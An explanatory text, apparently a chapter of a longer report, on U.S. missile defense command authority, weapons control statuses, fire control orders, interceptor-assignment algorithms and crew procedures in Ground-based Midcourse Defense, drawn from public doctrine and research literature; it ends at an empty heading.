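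The lack of clear authority to defend an ally is surprising, because the United States had been putting interceptors on ships in the Pacific for years. A ship's crew might have had the track, the interceptor and a valid firing solution, and still not have known whose permission they needed to fire. Their authority to fire in self-defense would not have covered protecting an ally. No crew had to resolve the question that weekend, because the missiles fell in the water.

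The head of the Navy then ordered its air and missile defense command to work out a command arrangement with the fleets. In February 2010 the Navy briefed the Joint Chiefs on the result, which combined centralized planning with decentralized execution and command by negation. The briefing and two Navy publications became the basis of guidance for Aegis ships.

Williams is the only source for the 2009 discussions, and he was arguing for more investment in Aegis command systems. He does not report who disagreed with whom, or whether any ship was in a position to fire. His account fits later documents, but the Navy may have had other reasons to revise its arrangements as more of its ships gained missile defense equipment.

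### What has changed, and what is not public

The first joint manual after the launches, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2012), added guidance on missile defense across the boundaries between combatant commanders. In the 2017 edition, the commander of the region under attack normally leads the defense, even if the missile comes from another commander's region, unless the President or the Secretary of Defense decides otherwise. U.S. Strategic Command coordinated planning between the regions until U.S. Space Command took over the job in 2023. Williams noted that coordination did not include the power to direct an engagement. These rules determine which commander is in charge, and that commander decides how far down to delegate the authority to fire, though agreements with allies may limit the choice.

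The Army is still deciding who should hold engagement authority in its newer short-range units, which travel with ground troops. *Maneuver Short Range Air Defense in Brigade Combat Team Operations*, a U.S. Army paper based on a training exercise, makes recommendations on who should hold this authority within a division and proposes that the Army turn such lessons into doctrine. In *Development Trend of U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations*, a Chinese paper, Zhang and Yu (2026) compared the 2025 field manual with the 2020 edition and found more emphasis on distributed and networked operations. If units spread out, more of them will work at a distance from the officers who supervise their fire, and they will depend more on the network and on the permissions they hold when they lose it.

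The manuals describe how authority can be delegated, but the rules of engagement and air defense plans that specify who holds it in a particular theater are generally secret. The services' shared handbook, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), which was being revised in 2025, requires a login to download, and some of its appendices are available only on a classified network. Outsiders learn about actual delegations mostly when an official describes one after a battle, as General Caine did with the lieutenant at Al Udeid. No comparable public account shows whether the captain of an American destroyer off Japan could fire today at a missile bound for Tokyo without asking for permission.

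## Weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold

Engagement authority does not permit a crew to fire at everything its radar finds. A higher commander issues a weapons control status, a standing order that sets how freely the crew may fire. American forces use three: free, tight and hold.

Under weapons free, crews may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under weapons hold, they may fire only in self-defense or on an order from the proper higher authority.

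These definitions come from the 2017 edition of the joint manual, *JP 3-01*. The U.S. Army used the same wording in its 2020 field manual. Both manuals now have newer editions, but the definitions seem to change little over time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Air Defence* (2003), which the ministry withdrew in 2019, has nearly identical definitions, but British naval forces said "safe" instead of "hold".

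Weapons free and weapons tight differ only in how crews treat unidentified objects. Suppose 100 friendly and 20 enemy aircraft cross a battery's area. Of the friendly aircraft, the defense identifies 94 correctly, fails to identify five and wrongly labels one as hostile. Of the enemy aircraft, it identifies 12 as hostile and fails to identify eight. Under tight, the crew may fire at 12 enemy aircraft and one friendly one. Under free, it may fire at all 20 enemy aircraft and six friendly ones. Moving from tight to free therefore exposes eight more enemy aircraft and five more friendly ones to fire.

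Weapons free becomes a worse trade as enemy aircraft become rarer. If only five enemy aircraft had come and the defense had identified the same share of them, weapons free would have exposed two more enemy aircraft to fire and still five more friendly ones. The British manual treats the status as a way for a commander to balance protection against the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft, and the choice depends on how confident the commander is about whose aircraft are in the sky.

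Weapons tight protects aircraft that the defense has failed to identify, but not friendly aircraft that it has misidentified as hostile.

A weapons control status does not transfer engagement authority. If a battalion has kept the decision on each engagement, a battery at weapons free must still ask the battalion's permission before firing.

### An unidentified aircraft and a ballistic missile

Suppose a battery is defending a port several kilometers away. Its radar detects an unidentified aircraft and a ballistic missile that the software predicts will land on the port. The crew holds engagement authority for both.

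| Status | Unidentified aircraft | Ballistic missile heading for the port |
|---|---|---|
| Free | The crew may fire | The crew may fire |
| Tight | The crew may not fire unless someone identifies the aircraft as hostile | The crew may fire, because the trajectory normally marks the missile as hostile |
| Hold | The crew may fire only on an order, or if the aircraft attacks the battery | The crew may fire only on an order, because the missile threatens the port and not the battery |

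The U.S. Army's criteria for identifying an aircraft as hostile may include starting an attack, appearing to be in position for one, or failing to send the right friendly identification code. The Army generally considers ballistic missiles hostile without such evidence, and it recommends basing the rules for them on their distinctive flight path.

For a ballistic missile, weapons free and weapons tight are almost the same, but weapons hold is very different. A commander who orders weapons hold for ballistic missiles withdraws most of the crew's pre-delegated authority to fire, and the crew may have 30 seconds to regain it. That is presumably why *JP 3-01* recommends rules of engagement that normally allow crews to fire at ballistic and cruise missiles as soon as they detect them.

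### Who sets a status, and what it covers

The area air defense commander sets the statuses and can delegate that power to subordinates. One reason to delegate, according to British doctrine, was that a senior commander may be unable to change the status quickly enough and a local one may see the situation better.

Commanders can set a status for a type of weapon, a volume of airspace or a type of target, and can limit it to certain hours. Aircraft and ballistic missiles can therefore carry different statuses at the same time. For example, an order might put ballistic missiles at free and aircraft at tight, then put aircraft in one corridor on hold from 14:00 to 14:30 while friendly bombers return through it. Ballistic missiles crossing the corridor during that half hour would still be at free.

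Aircraft and ballistic missiles have separate statuses because the consequences of error differ. A hold on aircraft during those 30 minutes protects the bombers, and the commander can still order a shot at an intruder. A hold on ballistic missiles would protect almost nothing, since friendly missiles normally fly away from the places under defense, and it could lead to the loss of the port. The corridor would not protect a bomber that the software had labeled as a missile.

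Commanders can also create a weapons free zone around a single place, such as an important government building, while the airspace outside it stays at tight or hold. The British version excluded airbases, which had their own type of defense zone, probably because damaged friendly aircraft, some with broken radios or identification equipment, have to land there.

Weapons control statuses are easy to confuse with the color-coded air defense warnings. Red means an attack is imminent or under way, yellow means one is probable, and white means one is improbable. Under *JP 3-01*, a change of color should not automatically trigger any particular action, but commanders should then reconsider several things, including the weapons control status. A battery may therefore still be at weapons tight under warning red.

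The status matters more to crews whose shots are less closely supervised. Patriot crews usually receive an order for each aircraft they engage, while crews of the Avenger, a short-range missile launcher on a truck, more often work from the status and what they can see. If any battery loses all its links, its commander continues under the last status received, so a time limit is valuable. If a battery is ordered to hold fire on aircraft until 14:30 while friendly bombers land, and it loses contact at 14:20, its crew knows at 14:31 that the order has expired. Without the time limit, the crew would have to guess whether the bombers had landed.

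### Orders about one target

While a weapons control status applies to whatever may appear, commanders use a fire control order to start or stop the engagement of a particular target. The U.S. Army listed five such orders in 2020, though not every type of unit can use all of them.

| Order | What the crew does | Interceptors already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Fires at the target | Not applicable |
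| Cover | Gets into position to fire and reports when it is tracking and ready | Not applicable |
| Cease fire, or cease engagement | Stops the firing sequence but may keep tracking | Continue to the target |
| Engage hold | Prevents the automatic mode from firing at the target | Continue to the target |
| Hold fire | Stops firing at once | Must not reach the target, if the crew can prevent it |

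These orders take effect whatever the status. "Engage" permits a shot under weapons hold, and "hold fire" stops one under weapons free.

Cease fire and hold fire correct different mistakes. Suppose two batteries are engaging the same enemy missile, and one has launched the first of its two interceptors. The battalion orders that battery to cease fire. Its second interceptor stays on the launcher, but the first flies on, since a hit would do no harm. If the target instead turns out to be an airliner, the battalion orders hold fire, and the crew must try to stop the interceptor already in flight.

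The British manual of 2003 simply required crews to destroy the missiles in flight, but whether they can depends on the equipment and the time left. Suppose an interceptor flies for 20 seconds. If someone needs ten seconds to notice the error and the order takes another five to reach the crew, the crew has five seconds to act. An interceptor that flies for ten minutes leaves far more time to reconsider.

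The vocabulary is a hazard because three different instructions contain the word "hold", and a crew that hears only that word over a bad radio link could reasonably follow any of them. "Weapons hold" restricts all firing in an area but, unlike "hold fire", does not call for the destruction of interceptors in flight. "Engage hold" affects one target and applies only to Patriot and THAAD units. Its main use is to stop the software from starting a second engagement of a target while the first is still under way.

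### What "weapons free" means in homeland defense

The U.S. Army's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense Operations* (2019), which replaced a 2016 edition, lists only two of these statuses, free and hold.

Under hold, the fire control system sends no launch plans to the launch equipment, and the interceptors cannot launch. Under free, the weapons release authority has given permission to engage a specific threat track. The system then generates and sends launch plans for that track, and any interceptor the crew is not keeping in reserve can launch.

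The U.S. Army also lists "weapons free" as a fire control order for this system, alongside cease fire and hold fire, and requires a separate order for each target. The phrase has in effect replaced "engage", and commanders give it by voice.

In a theater, a single declaration of weapons free for ballistic missiles lets a battery with engagement authority fire at every ballistic missile in the air, and at any that follow, until a commander changes the status. In homeland defense, the crew needs a separate authorization for each missile. If the theater declaration also covered aircraft, it would permit fire on every unidentified aircraft in the area, and the homeland system has no equivalent to that.

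Homeland defense has no weapons tight status and would have little use for one. Under weapons tight, crews fire only at targets they know to be hostile. In the homeland system, the engagement criteria already screen out other targets before anyone asks for permission to fire, and that permission covers one track. Free and tight also barely differ for ballistic missiles, as the table for the port showed.

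Weapons hold is also stricter in homeland defense. In a theater, it is an instruction to people, with an exception for self-defense. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense definition instead describes a condition of the machinery and contains no such exception. This is consistent with *JP 3-01*, which names the homeland system as the one exception to decentralized missile defense because it needs direction from a release authority whose power comes from the President.

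The narrow meaning of "weapons free" is safer for the people who use it, but it can cause confusion between homeland and theater defense. An officer who learned the phrase in homeland defense might take a theater commander's "weapons free" as permission for one shot. The reverse mistake would be worse, because a theater crew that heard "weapons free" about one missile could take it as permission to fire at anything it could not identify. Either mistake is unlikely because the two communities mostly use separate networks.

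### How status combines with firing mode

The weapons control status sets which targets a crew may fire at, and the firing mode determines whether a person has to act before the launcher fires. Commanders and crews set them separately, and the amount of human control depends on both.

In semi-automatic mode, weapons free widens the range of targets that the operator may engage, but the operator can still decide that an unidentified aircraft is probably an airliner and do nothing. If the operator is busy or confused, no interceptor launches.

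In automatic mode, the interceptor launches unless the operator intervenes. If the crew has set the software's criteria to match weapons free, the system treats a friendly aircraft with a broken identification transmitter as a target, and the operator can only veto the launch. On Patriot and THAAD, one form of this veto is "engage hold".

Weapons tight restores some protection for aircraft, because the software must have a reason to label a target hostile before the battery engages it. It restores very little for ballistic missiles, or for aircraft that the software misclassifies as ballistic missiles, because the trajectory alone is normally enough for the hostile label. In automatic mode, the operator therefore has the same veto over a ballistic engagement at weapons tight as at weapons free. Anyone who wants a person to approve each of those shots has to change the mode or impose a hold.

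A weapons hold takes precedence over automatic mode. In Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the software enforces the hold by withholding the launch plans. In theater missile defense, enforcement probably depends more on the crew. According to *JP 3-01*, American forces generally pass changes of status by voice and tactical chat, not over the data links that connect their weapons. A battery's software would then not receive the new status along with its tracks, so someone at the battery would have to receive the order and act on it, for instance by taking the system out of automatic mode or putting the launchers on standby.

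Until the crew changes the settings, the software continues under the old ones. If the commander's message takes ten seconds to arrive and the crew needs another ten to carry it out, a battery in automatic mode can still launch at a new target for 20 seconds after the commander has forbidden it. In semi-automatic mode, the operator could comply as soon as the message arrived, by not ordering a shot.

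## How software assigns interceptors to targets

A crew with permission to fire at every missile in the air still has to decide which interceptors to send at which missiles. There are more than two billion ways to assign 12 interceptors to six missiles, too many for a crew to compare in 30 seconds. Software can compare them, but only after people define what counts as a good result.

### The formula

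Most research on weapon-target assignment starts from one formula. Suppose missile *j* would do damage worth *vⱼ* if it got through, and interceptor *i* has a probability *pᵢⱼ* of destroying it. Let *xᵢⱼ* equal 1 if interceptor *i* flies at missile *j*, and 0 if it does not. The software looks for the assignments that make the expected damage as small as possible:

*expected damage = Σⱼ vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ*

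The product (Π) of the chances that each interceptor sent at a missile fails is the chance that the missile survives them all. The formula multiplies that chance by the missile's value and adds up the results (Σ) for all missiles. If a missile has a value of 10 and faces two interceptors that each succeed 70 percent of the time, it adds 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the total.

Each interceptor can fly at only one missile, and the defense cannot fire more interceptors than it has ready. If an interceptor cannot reach a missile in time, the software sets the probability *p* to zero for that pair. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) also assigns a penalty to each shot, so its program stops firing when the penalty for another shot would exceed the damage that shot prevents.

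A good assignment depends on accurate estimates of *p*, the chance that one interceptor stops a missile. These estimates come from tests and simulations. If engineers believe *p* is 0.7 but it is 0.5, two interceptors will stop a missile 75 percent of the time instead of the expected 91 percent. In *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, a progress report from MIT around 1989, Hosein and Athans tried different values of *p* in an example with 200 interceptors and 100 missiles. Above 0.5, small changes in *p* made a large difference to how much of the defended value survived.

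### Where the problem came from and how hard it is

Alan Manne published an early version of the problem in *A Target-Assignment Problem* (1958). He noticed that it resembled the problem of matching workers to jobs, and he showed that linear programming, a standard planning method, would usually come close to the best answer. In *On Optimum Target Assignments* (1959), denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling gave an algorithm for targets of unequal value. The early models mostly concerned attacks on enemy targets, whereas in missile defense the targets are incoming missiles, whose value depends on what they threaten.

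In 1986 Stuart Lloyd and Hans Witsenhausen proved that the general problem is NP-complete. No known method always finds the best answer to such problems in a time that grows manageably with their size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Twenty interceptors can be assigned to 20 missiles in about 10²⁶ ways, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than three billion years to try them all.

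The proof concerns the worst case, however, so good methods may still exist for particular cases. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) describes one that gets as close to the best answer as the user wants, in reasonable time, if the number of targets is fixed. Exact methods have also improved. In 2007, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* noted that no exact method could yet handle 20 weapons and 20 targets, and introduced ones that could handle 80 of each. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) describes a method that found exact answers in seconds to problems that had taken hours, and that handled 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop.

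Computing power is probably no longer the main obstacle to assigning interceptors for a single round of shots. It is harder to estimate kill probabilities accurately and to plan several rounds in which each depends on the results of the last.

The algorithms in fielded systems are not public, but one Cold War design is. *A Suite of Weapon Assignment Algorithms for a SDI Mid-Course Battle Manager* (Metler, Preston and Hofmann, 1990) describes software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's program to stop a Soviet missile attack. The design allowed for up to 100,000 objects and 10,000 weapons, far too many for an exact solution at the time. The software grouped nearby objects into swarms, chose which places to defend, and then assigned shots using fast approximate methods.

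They also found that the problem becomes much easier if each missile may receive only one shot, because it is then the same as matching workers to jobs. A firing doctrine simplifies the problem in a similar way: once commanders have fixed the number of shots per missile, the software only has to choose which interceptors to use and when to launch them. Ground-based Midcourse Defense goes further by using battle plans that people prepare in advance.

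### One interceptor at a time

The simplest approximate method is a greedy algorithm. The program assigns one interceptor at a time to the missile where it prevents the most damage, then recalculates before assigning the next.

Suppose three missiles are heading for a port, an airfield and a supply depot, which planners have valued at 10, 6 and 1. The defense has five identical interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of success. The table shows how much expected damage each successive interceptor would prevent.

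| Missile heading for | Value | First interceptor | Second interceptor | Third interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 10 | 7.00 | 2.10 | 0.63 |
| Airfield | 6 | 4.20 | 1.26 | 0.38 |
| Depot | 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The program picks the five largest reductions in expected damage, in order: 7.00, 4.20, 2.10, 1.26 and 0.70. It sends two interceptors at the missile heading for the port, two at the one heading for the airfield and a single interceptor at the one heading for the depot. The total expected damage falls from 17 to 1.74.

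When the interceptors are identical, each extra shot at a missile is worth less than the one before, so the program can choose the best available shot each time and no other assignment will do better.

Greedy assignment can fail when the interceptors differ. In an example from Metler and colleagues, three weapons, each with one shot, face three objects of equal value. The table gives the kill probabilities.

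| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Weapon 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weapon 3 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.50 |

The greedy program sends weapon 1 at object 3 and weapon 2 at object 1, since both shots have a 70 percent chance of destroying their target. Weapon 3 cannot hit object 2, so the program adds it to object 1, and nothing is left for object 2. On average this destroys 1.595 objects. Sending weapon 2 at object 2 and weapon 3 at object 1 instead would destroy 1.95. Metler and colleagues added a step that looks for moves and swaps that improve the result after the greedy program finishes, and in this example it finds the best answer.

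Launchers that cannot coordinate let more missiles through. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proved that the best way to fire identical interceptors at identical threats in one volley is to spread them as evenly as possible. Assigning them at random, as uncoordinated launchers might, is worse, and the gap can be large. If six interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of success, face three missiles, an even spread lets through 0.27 missiles on average and random assignment lets through 0.61. This is a reason to have one command post choose among several batteries, as IBCS is meant to do.

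### Several missiles aimed at one place

The formula adds up damage missile by missile, which makes sense if each missile threatens something different. It can give misleading results when several missiles are heading for the same place and one is enough to destroy it.

Hosein and Athans worked through a case with ten places of equal value, ten missiles aimed at each, and 200 interceptors, each with a 60 percent chance of stopping a missile. Spreading the interceptors evenly assigns two to each missile, which leaves each missile a 16 percent chance of getting through. A place survives only if all ten of its missiles are stopped, which happens 17 percent of the time (0.84¹⁰), so on average fewer than two of the ten places survive.

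The single volley that saves the most places, 3.9 on average, abandons five places and fires four interceptors at every missile heading for the other five. The formula would instead favor the even spread, which lets about 16 missiles through, compared with about 51 for the plan that abandons five places. A commander who found it unacceptable to leave half the places undefended would have to forbid it in advance, for instance by requiring a minimum number of shots for each place.

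### Salvo or shoot-look-shoot

A defense that has enough interceptors to assign two to each incoming missile can fire a salvo, launching both without waiting for a result. It can also use "shoot-look-shoot", which means launching one, checking whether it hit, and launching the other only after a miss.

At *p* = 0.7, both methods stop the missile 91 percent of the time, because it gets through only if both interceptors fail, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The salvo always uses two interceptors. If kill assessment is perfect, shoot-look-shoot uses a second one only 30 percent of the time, for an average of 1.3 interceptors per missile.

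Against ten missiles, salvos use 20 interceptors and shoot-look-shoot uses 13 on average. A commander cannot plan on the average because some raids will involve more misses. Fifteen interceptors, ten for first shots and five for second shots, would be enough about 95 percent of the time.

Waiting for results also lets the defense send its remaining interceptors where they are still useful. In Hosein and Athans's example with ten places, firing 100 of the 200 interceptors first and assigning the rest after seeing the results saves at least 7.1 places on average, compared with 3.9 for the best single volley. With two rounds, the defense can start by protecting all ten. They concluded that feedback roughly doubles effectiveness in the cases they tried, which assumed perfect information between rounds.

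Salvos are especially expensive in orbit. Some observers have suggested building cheaper, less reliable space-based interceptors and firing two at each missile. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) points out that this would double the number in orbit, so each interceptor would have to cost and weigh half as much to keep the total cost and weight the same. The American Physical Society estimates that defending against four liquid-fuel missiles would take 1,600 interceptors, assuming one shot at each missile and no time for a human decision. Two shots at each missile would take 3,200.

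### Whether there is time for a second look

Shoot-look-shoot requires enough time for two interceptor flights and an assessment of the first shot between them. In the earlier intercontinental example, the track became firm at 300 seconds and the latest useful intercept came at 1,500, which left 1,200 seconds. Each flight takes 600 seconds, so if the assessment takes 60, the full sequence needs 1,260 seconds and does not fit.

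The second interceptor has to launch by 900 seconds, so the assessment of whether the first one hit must begin by 840 seconds. For the first interceptor to reach the missile by then, it must launch by 240 seconds. The track is not firm until 300 seconds, so the defense is a minute short even if deciding takes no time. It therefore has to fire all its interceptors before it can see whether any of them has hit.

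Fairly small changes would allow time for a second look. If using only two booster stages shortened each flight by 60 seconds and allowed the last useful intercept to come 60 seconds later, the first launch could wait until 420 seconds, leaving two minutes for decisions. Real flight times also depend on where the interceptor meets the warhead, so the two shots would take different amounts of time.

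In the short-range example, the track became firm at 240 seconds, the interceptor took 20 seconds to reach the target, and the latest useful intercept was at 290 seconds. A crew that fired at once would see the result at 260 seconds and have to launch again by 270. That leaves ten seconds for the assessment and both launch decisions, so shoot-look-shoot would work only if the crew gave up nearly all of its time to think.

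Different systems can also provide the second chance to intercept a missile. One might engage it above the atmosphere and another lower down, after the result of the first attempt is known. Collins told senators that layering engagements this way raises the probability of a successful intercept.

### Shots that fail for the same reason

The formula multiplies the chances of failure, which is correct only if the shots fail independently. Two interceptors of the same type, guided by the same track, may well fail together. If the software has mistaken a decoy for the warhead, both will fly at the decoy.

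Suppose that a shared problem of this kind defeats every interceptor 20 percent of the time, and that otherwise each interceptor succeeds 87.5 percent of the time. A single shot still works 70 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.875), so single-shot tests would not reveal the difference.

| Interceptors fired | Chance of success if failures are independent | Chance of success with the shared problem |
|---|---|---|
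| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 79% |
| 4 | 99% | 80% |

Firing more interceptors cannot raise the chance of stopping the missile above 80 percent, so a commander who fires four and expects near certainty still faces at least a one-in-five chance that the city is hit.

Shoot-look-shoot saves interceptors here too, but the second shot will fail like the first unless something changes between shots, such as a better track or a different kind of interceptor. Layered defenses have an advantage that the formula does not capture, because an interceptor from another system, using its own sensors, is less likely to share the flaw.

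### Mistakes in kill assessment

Shoot-look-shoot also depends on judging the first shot correctly. If kill assessment mistakes a live warhead for a destroyed one, the defense does not fire again, and the opposite error can waste an interceptor. Even when the assessment correctly identifies a collision, the interceptor may have struck a decoy or a piece of debris instead of the warhead.

The table assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally common and that each interceptor has an independent 70 percent chance of success.

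| Method | Chance of stopping the missile | Interceptors used on average |
|---|---|---|
| Salvo of two | 91% | 2 |
| Shoot-look-shoot, no mistakes | 91% | 1.30 |
| Shoot-look-shoot, 10% mistaken reports | 89% | 1.34 |
| Shoot-look-shoot, 30% mistaken reports | 85% | 1.42 |

Even with poor assessment, shoot-look-shoot uses far fewer interceptors, but six points of protection is a lot to give up if the missile is carrying a nuclear warhead toward a city. If a conventional warhead is headed for a runway, many commanders would accept the loss to save interceptors for the next attack.

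Wrongly reporting a hit is worse than wrongly reporting a miss, because it can lead to deaths rather than a wasted interceptor. People can set the software to report a hit only when the evidence is strong, which makes false hits rarer but false misses more common. Someone must decide beforehand whether to treat the warhead as live if the evidence is still unclear when the second interceptor has to launch.

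### The human choices inside the program

People make many of the important decisions about an engagement when they choose the program's settings.

Planners set the values, and small changes in them can change the assignment. In the example with five interceptors, the last one went to the depot because it was expected to prevent a loss of 0.70 there, against 0.63 as a third shot at the missile heading for the port. If planners had given the depot a value of 0.8 instead of 1, the first figure would have been 0.56, and the depot would have had no defense. Nobody can measure a depot's value that precisely. The result also depends on assuming that failures are independent. With the shared problem described above, a third shot at the port's missile would prevent a loss of only about 0.11, and the depot would get the interceptor even at a value of 0.8.

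People also choose the program's goal. Suppose four interceptors face two missiles, one easy to hit (80 percent per shot) and one hard (20 percent). Firing two at each destroys 1.32 missiles on average and destroys both 35 percent of the time. Firing one at the easy missile and three at the hard one destroys slightly fewer on average, 1.29, but destroys both 39 percent of the time. If either missile would sink the ship, the captain should prefer the second plan, but a program that maximizes the average number destroyed will choose the first.

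*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three such goals: clearing the threats quickly, clearing them all by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible. In its model, the defense fires a fixed number of shots each round and learns the results afterwards. When all the threats are equally hard to hit, spreading fire evenly is best for all three goals. Otherwise the best plan depends on the goal, although an even spread remains a sensible choice when nobody knows which threats are harder to hit. Because the defense must use every available shot in each round, the model gives little guidance on when to hold fire.

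Other settings usually determine how many interceptors to save for later attacks. Commanders may limit the number of shots per missile and keep a reserve. Metler and colleagues' design limited the total number of shots and the number in each period, and one of its algorithms could stop when the next shot would add less than a preset amount. In the depot example, requiring each shot to add at least 1 would have saved the last interceptor for a later attack.

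Every setting, including the default, reflects a judgment about how much later attacks should count. With no limit on shots and no penalty per shot, a program will assign its last interceptor to prevent a trivial amount of expected damage, because the formula gives an unused interceptor no value. Someone has to choose the setting, and an operator who sees only the recommended shots may not know what that person chose.

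### Programs that learn

*A Neural Network-Based Optimization Algorithm for the Static Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, a paper from the late 1980s, used a neural network to assign interceptors in ballistic missile defense. The command system set the maximum number of interceptors per incoming missile.

Recent work often uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) trained a program to choose which drone to engage next. Across 500 simulated attacks, average damage to the defended zones was about 22 percent lower than with hand-written rules. The attacks varied in the drones' starting positions, speed, size and explosive power. Blocking pointless choices in the simulator, such as firing at a drone already destroyed, made training about ten times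 faster.

These results may not carry over to ballistic missiles, which come with decoys and give the defense far fewer shots. Improving on hand-written rules also doesn't show how close the program came to the best possible answer. For a single volley, exact solvers are now fast enough that a learned program offers little benefit. A learned program is more likely to help when shots come in rounds and each choice affects the next, because exact planning then becomes very slow.

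*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes using a large language model to reassign interceptors as an engagement develops. Standard methods usually assign interceptors before calculating their flight paths, which the paper argues makes it harder to adapt. A language model would have to answer within the decision window and give the same answer to the same situation, and an operator would struggle to check its reasoning in 30 seconds.

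A program trained to reduce damage still depends on the human choices described above. Someone has to decide how much each zone matters, and that judgment is harder to find and change after training than a value in a table.

Neither project describes a fielded system. The assignment software in American missile defenses is secret enough that outsiders cannot rule out a learned component.

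## Ground-based Midcourse Defense

In the homeland defense system, people plan most of the matching of interceptors to missiles before an attack, and the software applies their plan when one comes. The soldiers on duty confirm that a missile meets the criteria for firing, get permission to engage it, and step in where the plan does not fit.

The most detailed public description is still the U.S. Army's October 2019 manual. It appears to be the latest public edition, and the Army's broader field manual of August 2023 refers readers to it. Both came out before the units moved to a different command in October 2023, so their accounts of the chain of command are partly out of date.

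### Two control rooms and ten soldiers

Soldiers run the system from two control rooms, which the Army calls nodes. The 100th Missile Defense Brigade staffs the missile defense element at Schriever Space Force Base in Colorado, and its 49th Missile Defense Battalion staffs the fire direction center at Fort Greely, Alaska. According to the Arms Control Association's *Current U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance*, 40 of the 44 interceptors are in silos at Fort Greely and the other four are at Vandenberg in California.

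Each node has a crew of five on duty at all times. The brigade and battalion commanders described the jobs in a Breaking Defense interview, *Here's how the soldiers assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles*. A director and a deputy director assess the situation and make the decisions. Sensor operators analyze data from satellites and radars and suggest courses of action, but they do not operate any sensors. The rest of the crew handles secure communications and the actions needed to launch.

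The Colorado crew deals with Northern Command and thinks ahead to possible further launches, while the Alaska crew fights the current battle. If one node fails, the other does both jobs. An electronic token marks which node's server leads, so that every terminal shows the same tracks. The node in better working order normally holds it. Each node has six workstations for its five people, and any of them can log in to any position from any workstation.

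A missile defense officer at Northern Command links the crews to its commander. Some other headquarters have terminals that display the battle, but nobody can control fire from them.

New crew members take a seven-week course and must score at least 90 percent on every written exam. The Army's Space and Missile Defense Command certifies each crew every six months. A crew typically spends the first four or five hours of its 12-hour shift on simulated attacks, using the same consoles it would use in a real one. The commanders said it could switch back to live operations within seconds. The simulations keep crews in practice, but crews must never confuse a simulated missile with a real one.

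### From detection to permission

The U.S. Army illustrates an engagement in 14 steps. The table condenses them and adds the orders that crews can give along the way.

| Stage | What the sensors and software do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites detect the launch, and a ground station alerts both nodes | Crews start to follow the missile |
| First tracking | Forward radars and Aegis ships track the missile and send their data to fire control | Crews watch the track develop |
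| Threat determination | Fire control predicts the impact point and puts the system on alert if it lies in the defended area | Crews can also declare the alert by hand |
| Check | Fire control recommends a response | Crews verify that the missile meets the engagement criteria |
| Permission | The interceptors cannot launch | The crew director asks the weapons release authority for "weapons free" against that missile |
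| Status change | Fire control accepts the new status | Two crew members at one node enter and confirm it |
| Refinement | Fire control directs more radars to the missile and may wait for a clearer picture | Crews check that the number of interceptors suits the threat |
| Launch | Fire control sends instructions to the radars, the communications terminals and the interceptor, which launches shortly afterwards | Crews can stop the firing sequence |
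| Flight | The kill vehicle receives updates, picks out the warhead and steers into it | Crews can order "hold fire", if the equipment can still prevent the intercept |
| Assessment | A radar may report whether the interceptor hit | Crews move on to any remaining threats |

Software makes the first important judgment, that a missile threatens the defended area, and alerts the rest of the system without waiting for human input. The accuracy of that judgment is limited by the accuracy of the predicted impact point and by where planners have drawn the area's boundary.

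The crew then checks the result against criteria that Northern Command has written. They look at the predicted impact points, the number of incoming warheads and the time available to engage them. Most of this information comes from the same sensors the software uses, so the check is not fully independent. The crew mainly contributes knowledge from outside the system, such as intelligence that another launch may follow.

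In the Army's example, the crew asks for permission to engage before fire control directs additional radars to the missile, and perhaps before anyone knows which object in the cluster is the warhead. The person who grants permission may have less precise information than the software will have when it launches the interceptors. This difference matters less because the release authority mainly has to know that the missile is headed for the United States. Finding the warhead takes longer and matters most for aiming.

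Some forward radars and ships support both regional commanders and homeland defense. According to the U.S. Army, homeland defense has priority if both need the same radar or ship at once. A commander fighting a regional battle could therefore lose some of a radar's capacity.

### The two-person rule and the safety switches

When the release authority grants permission, the missile defense officer passes it to the director in Colorado, who orders weapons control status changed from hold to free. Two crew members at the same node must carry out the order, one entering the change and the other confirming it. They follow the same procedure to return to hold. The missile defense officer cannot make the change.

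This rule protects against a slip or misconduct by one person. It does little to catch a bad decision, because both soldiers act on the same order and see the same tracks.

A second safeguard, the ground safety device, sits between the launch equipment and the interceptors. It is a panel of electromechanical switches that soldiers can use to block or enable launch communications to the silos. The crew at Fort Greely monitors the device there, and Detachment 1, a small unit of the brigade, monitors it at Vandenberg. If fire control sent launch instructions by mistake while the switches were set to block them, the interceptors should not launch. The device also adds a step that can go wrong in a real attack, because an authorized interceptor could not launch until someone enabled communications.

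The detachment performed this job in a flight test on September 12, 2021. *100th Missile Defense Brigade assists with MDA flight test* (Sheely, 2021) describes the detachment's soldiers as the "necessary human-in-the-loop" for the launch. Staff Sergeant Kevin Orellana, on duty in the Vandenberg operations center, carried out the functions that the interceptor needed to launch. Soldiers like him do not decide whether to engage a missile. Here the phrase refers to the person who enables the equipment, whereas in most debates about automated weapons it refers to the person who approves the attack.

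### From permission to impact

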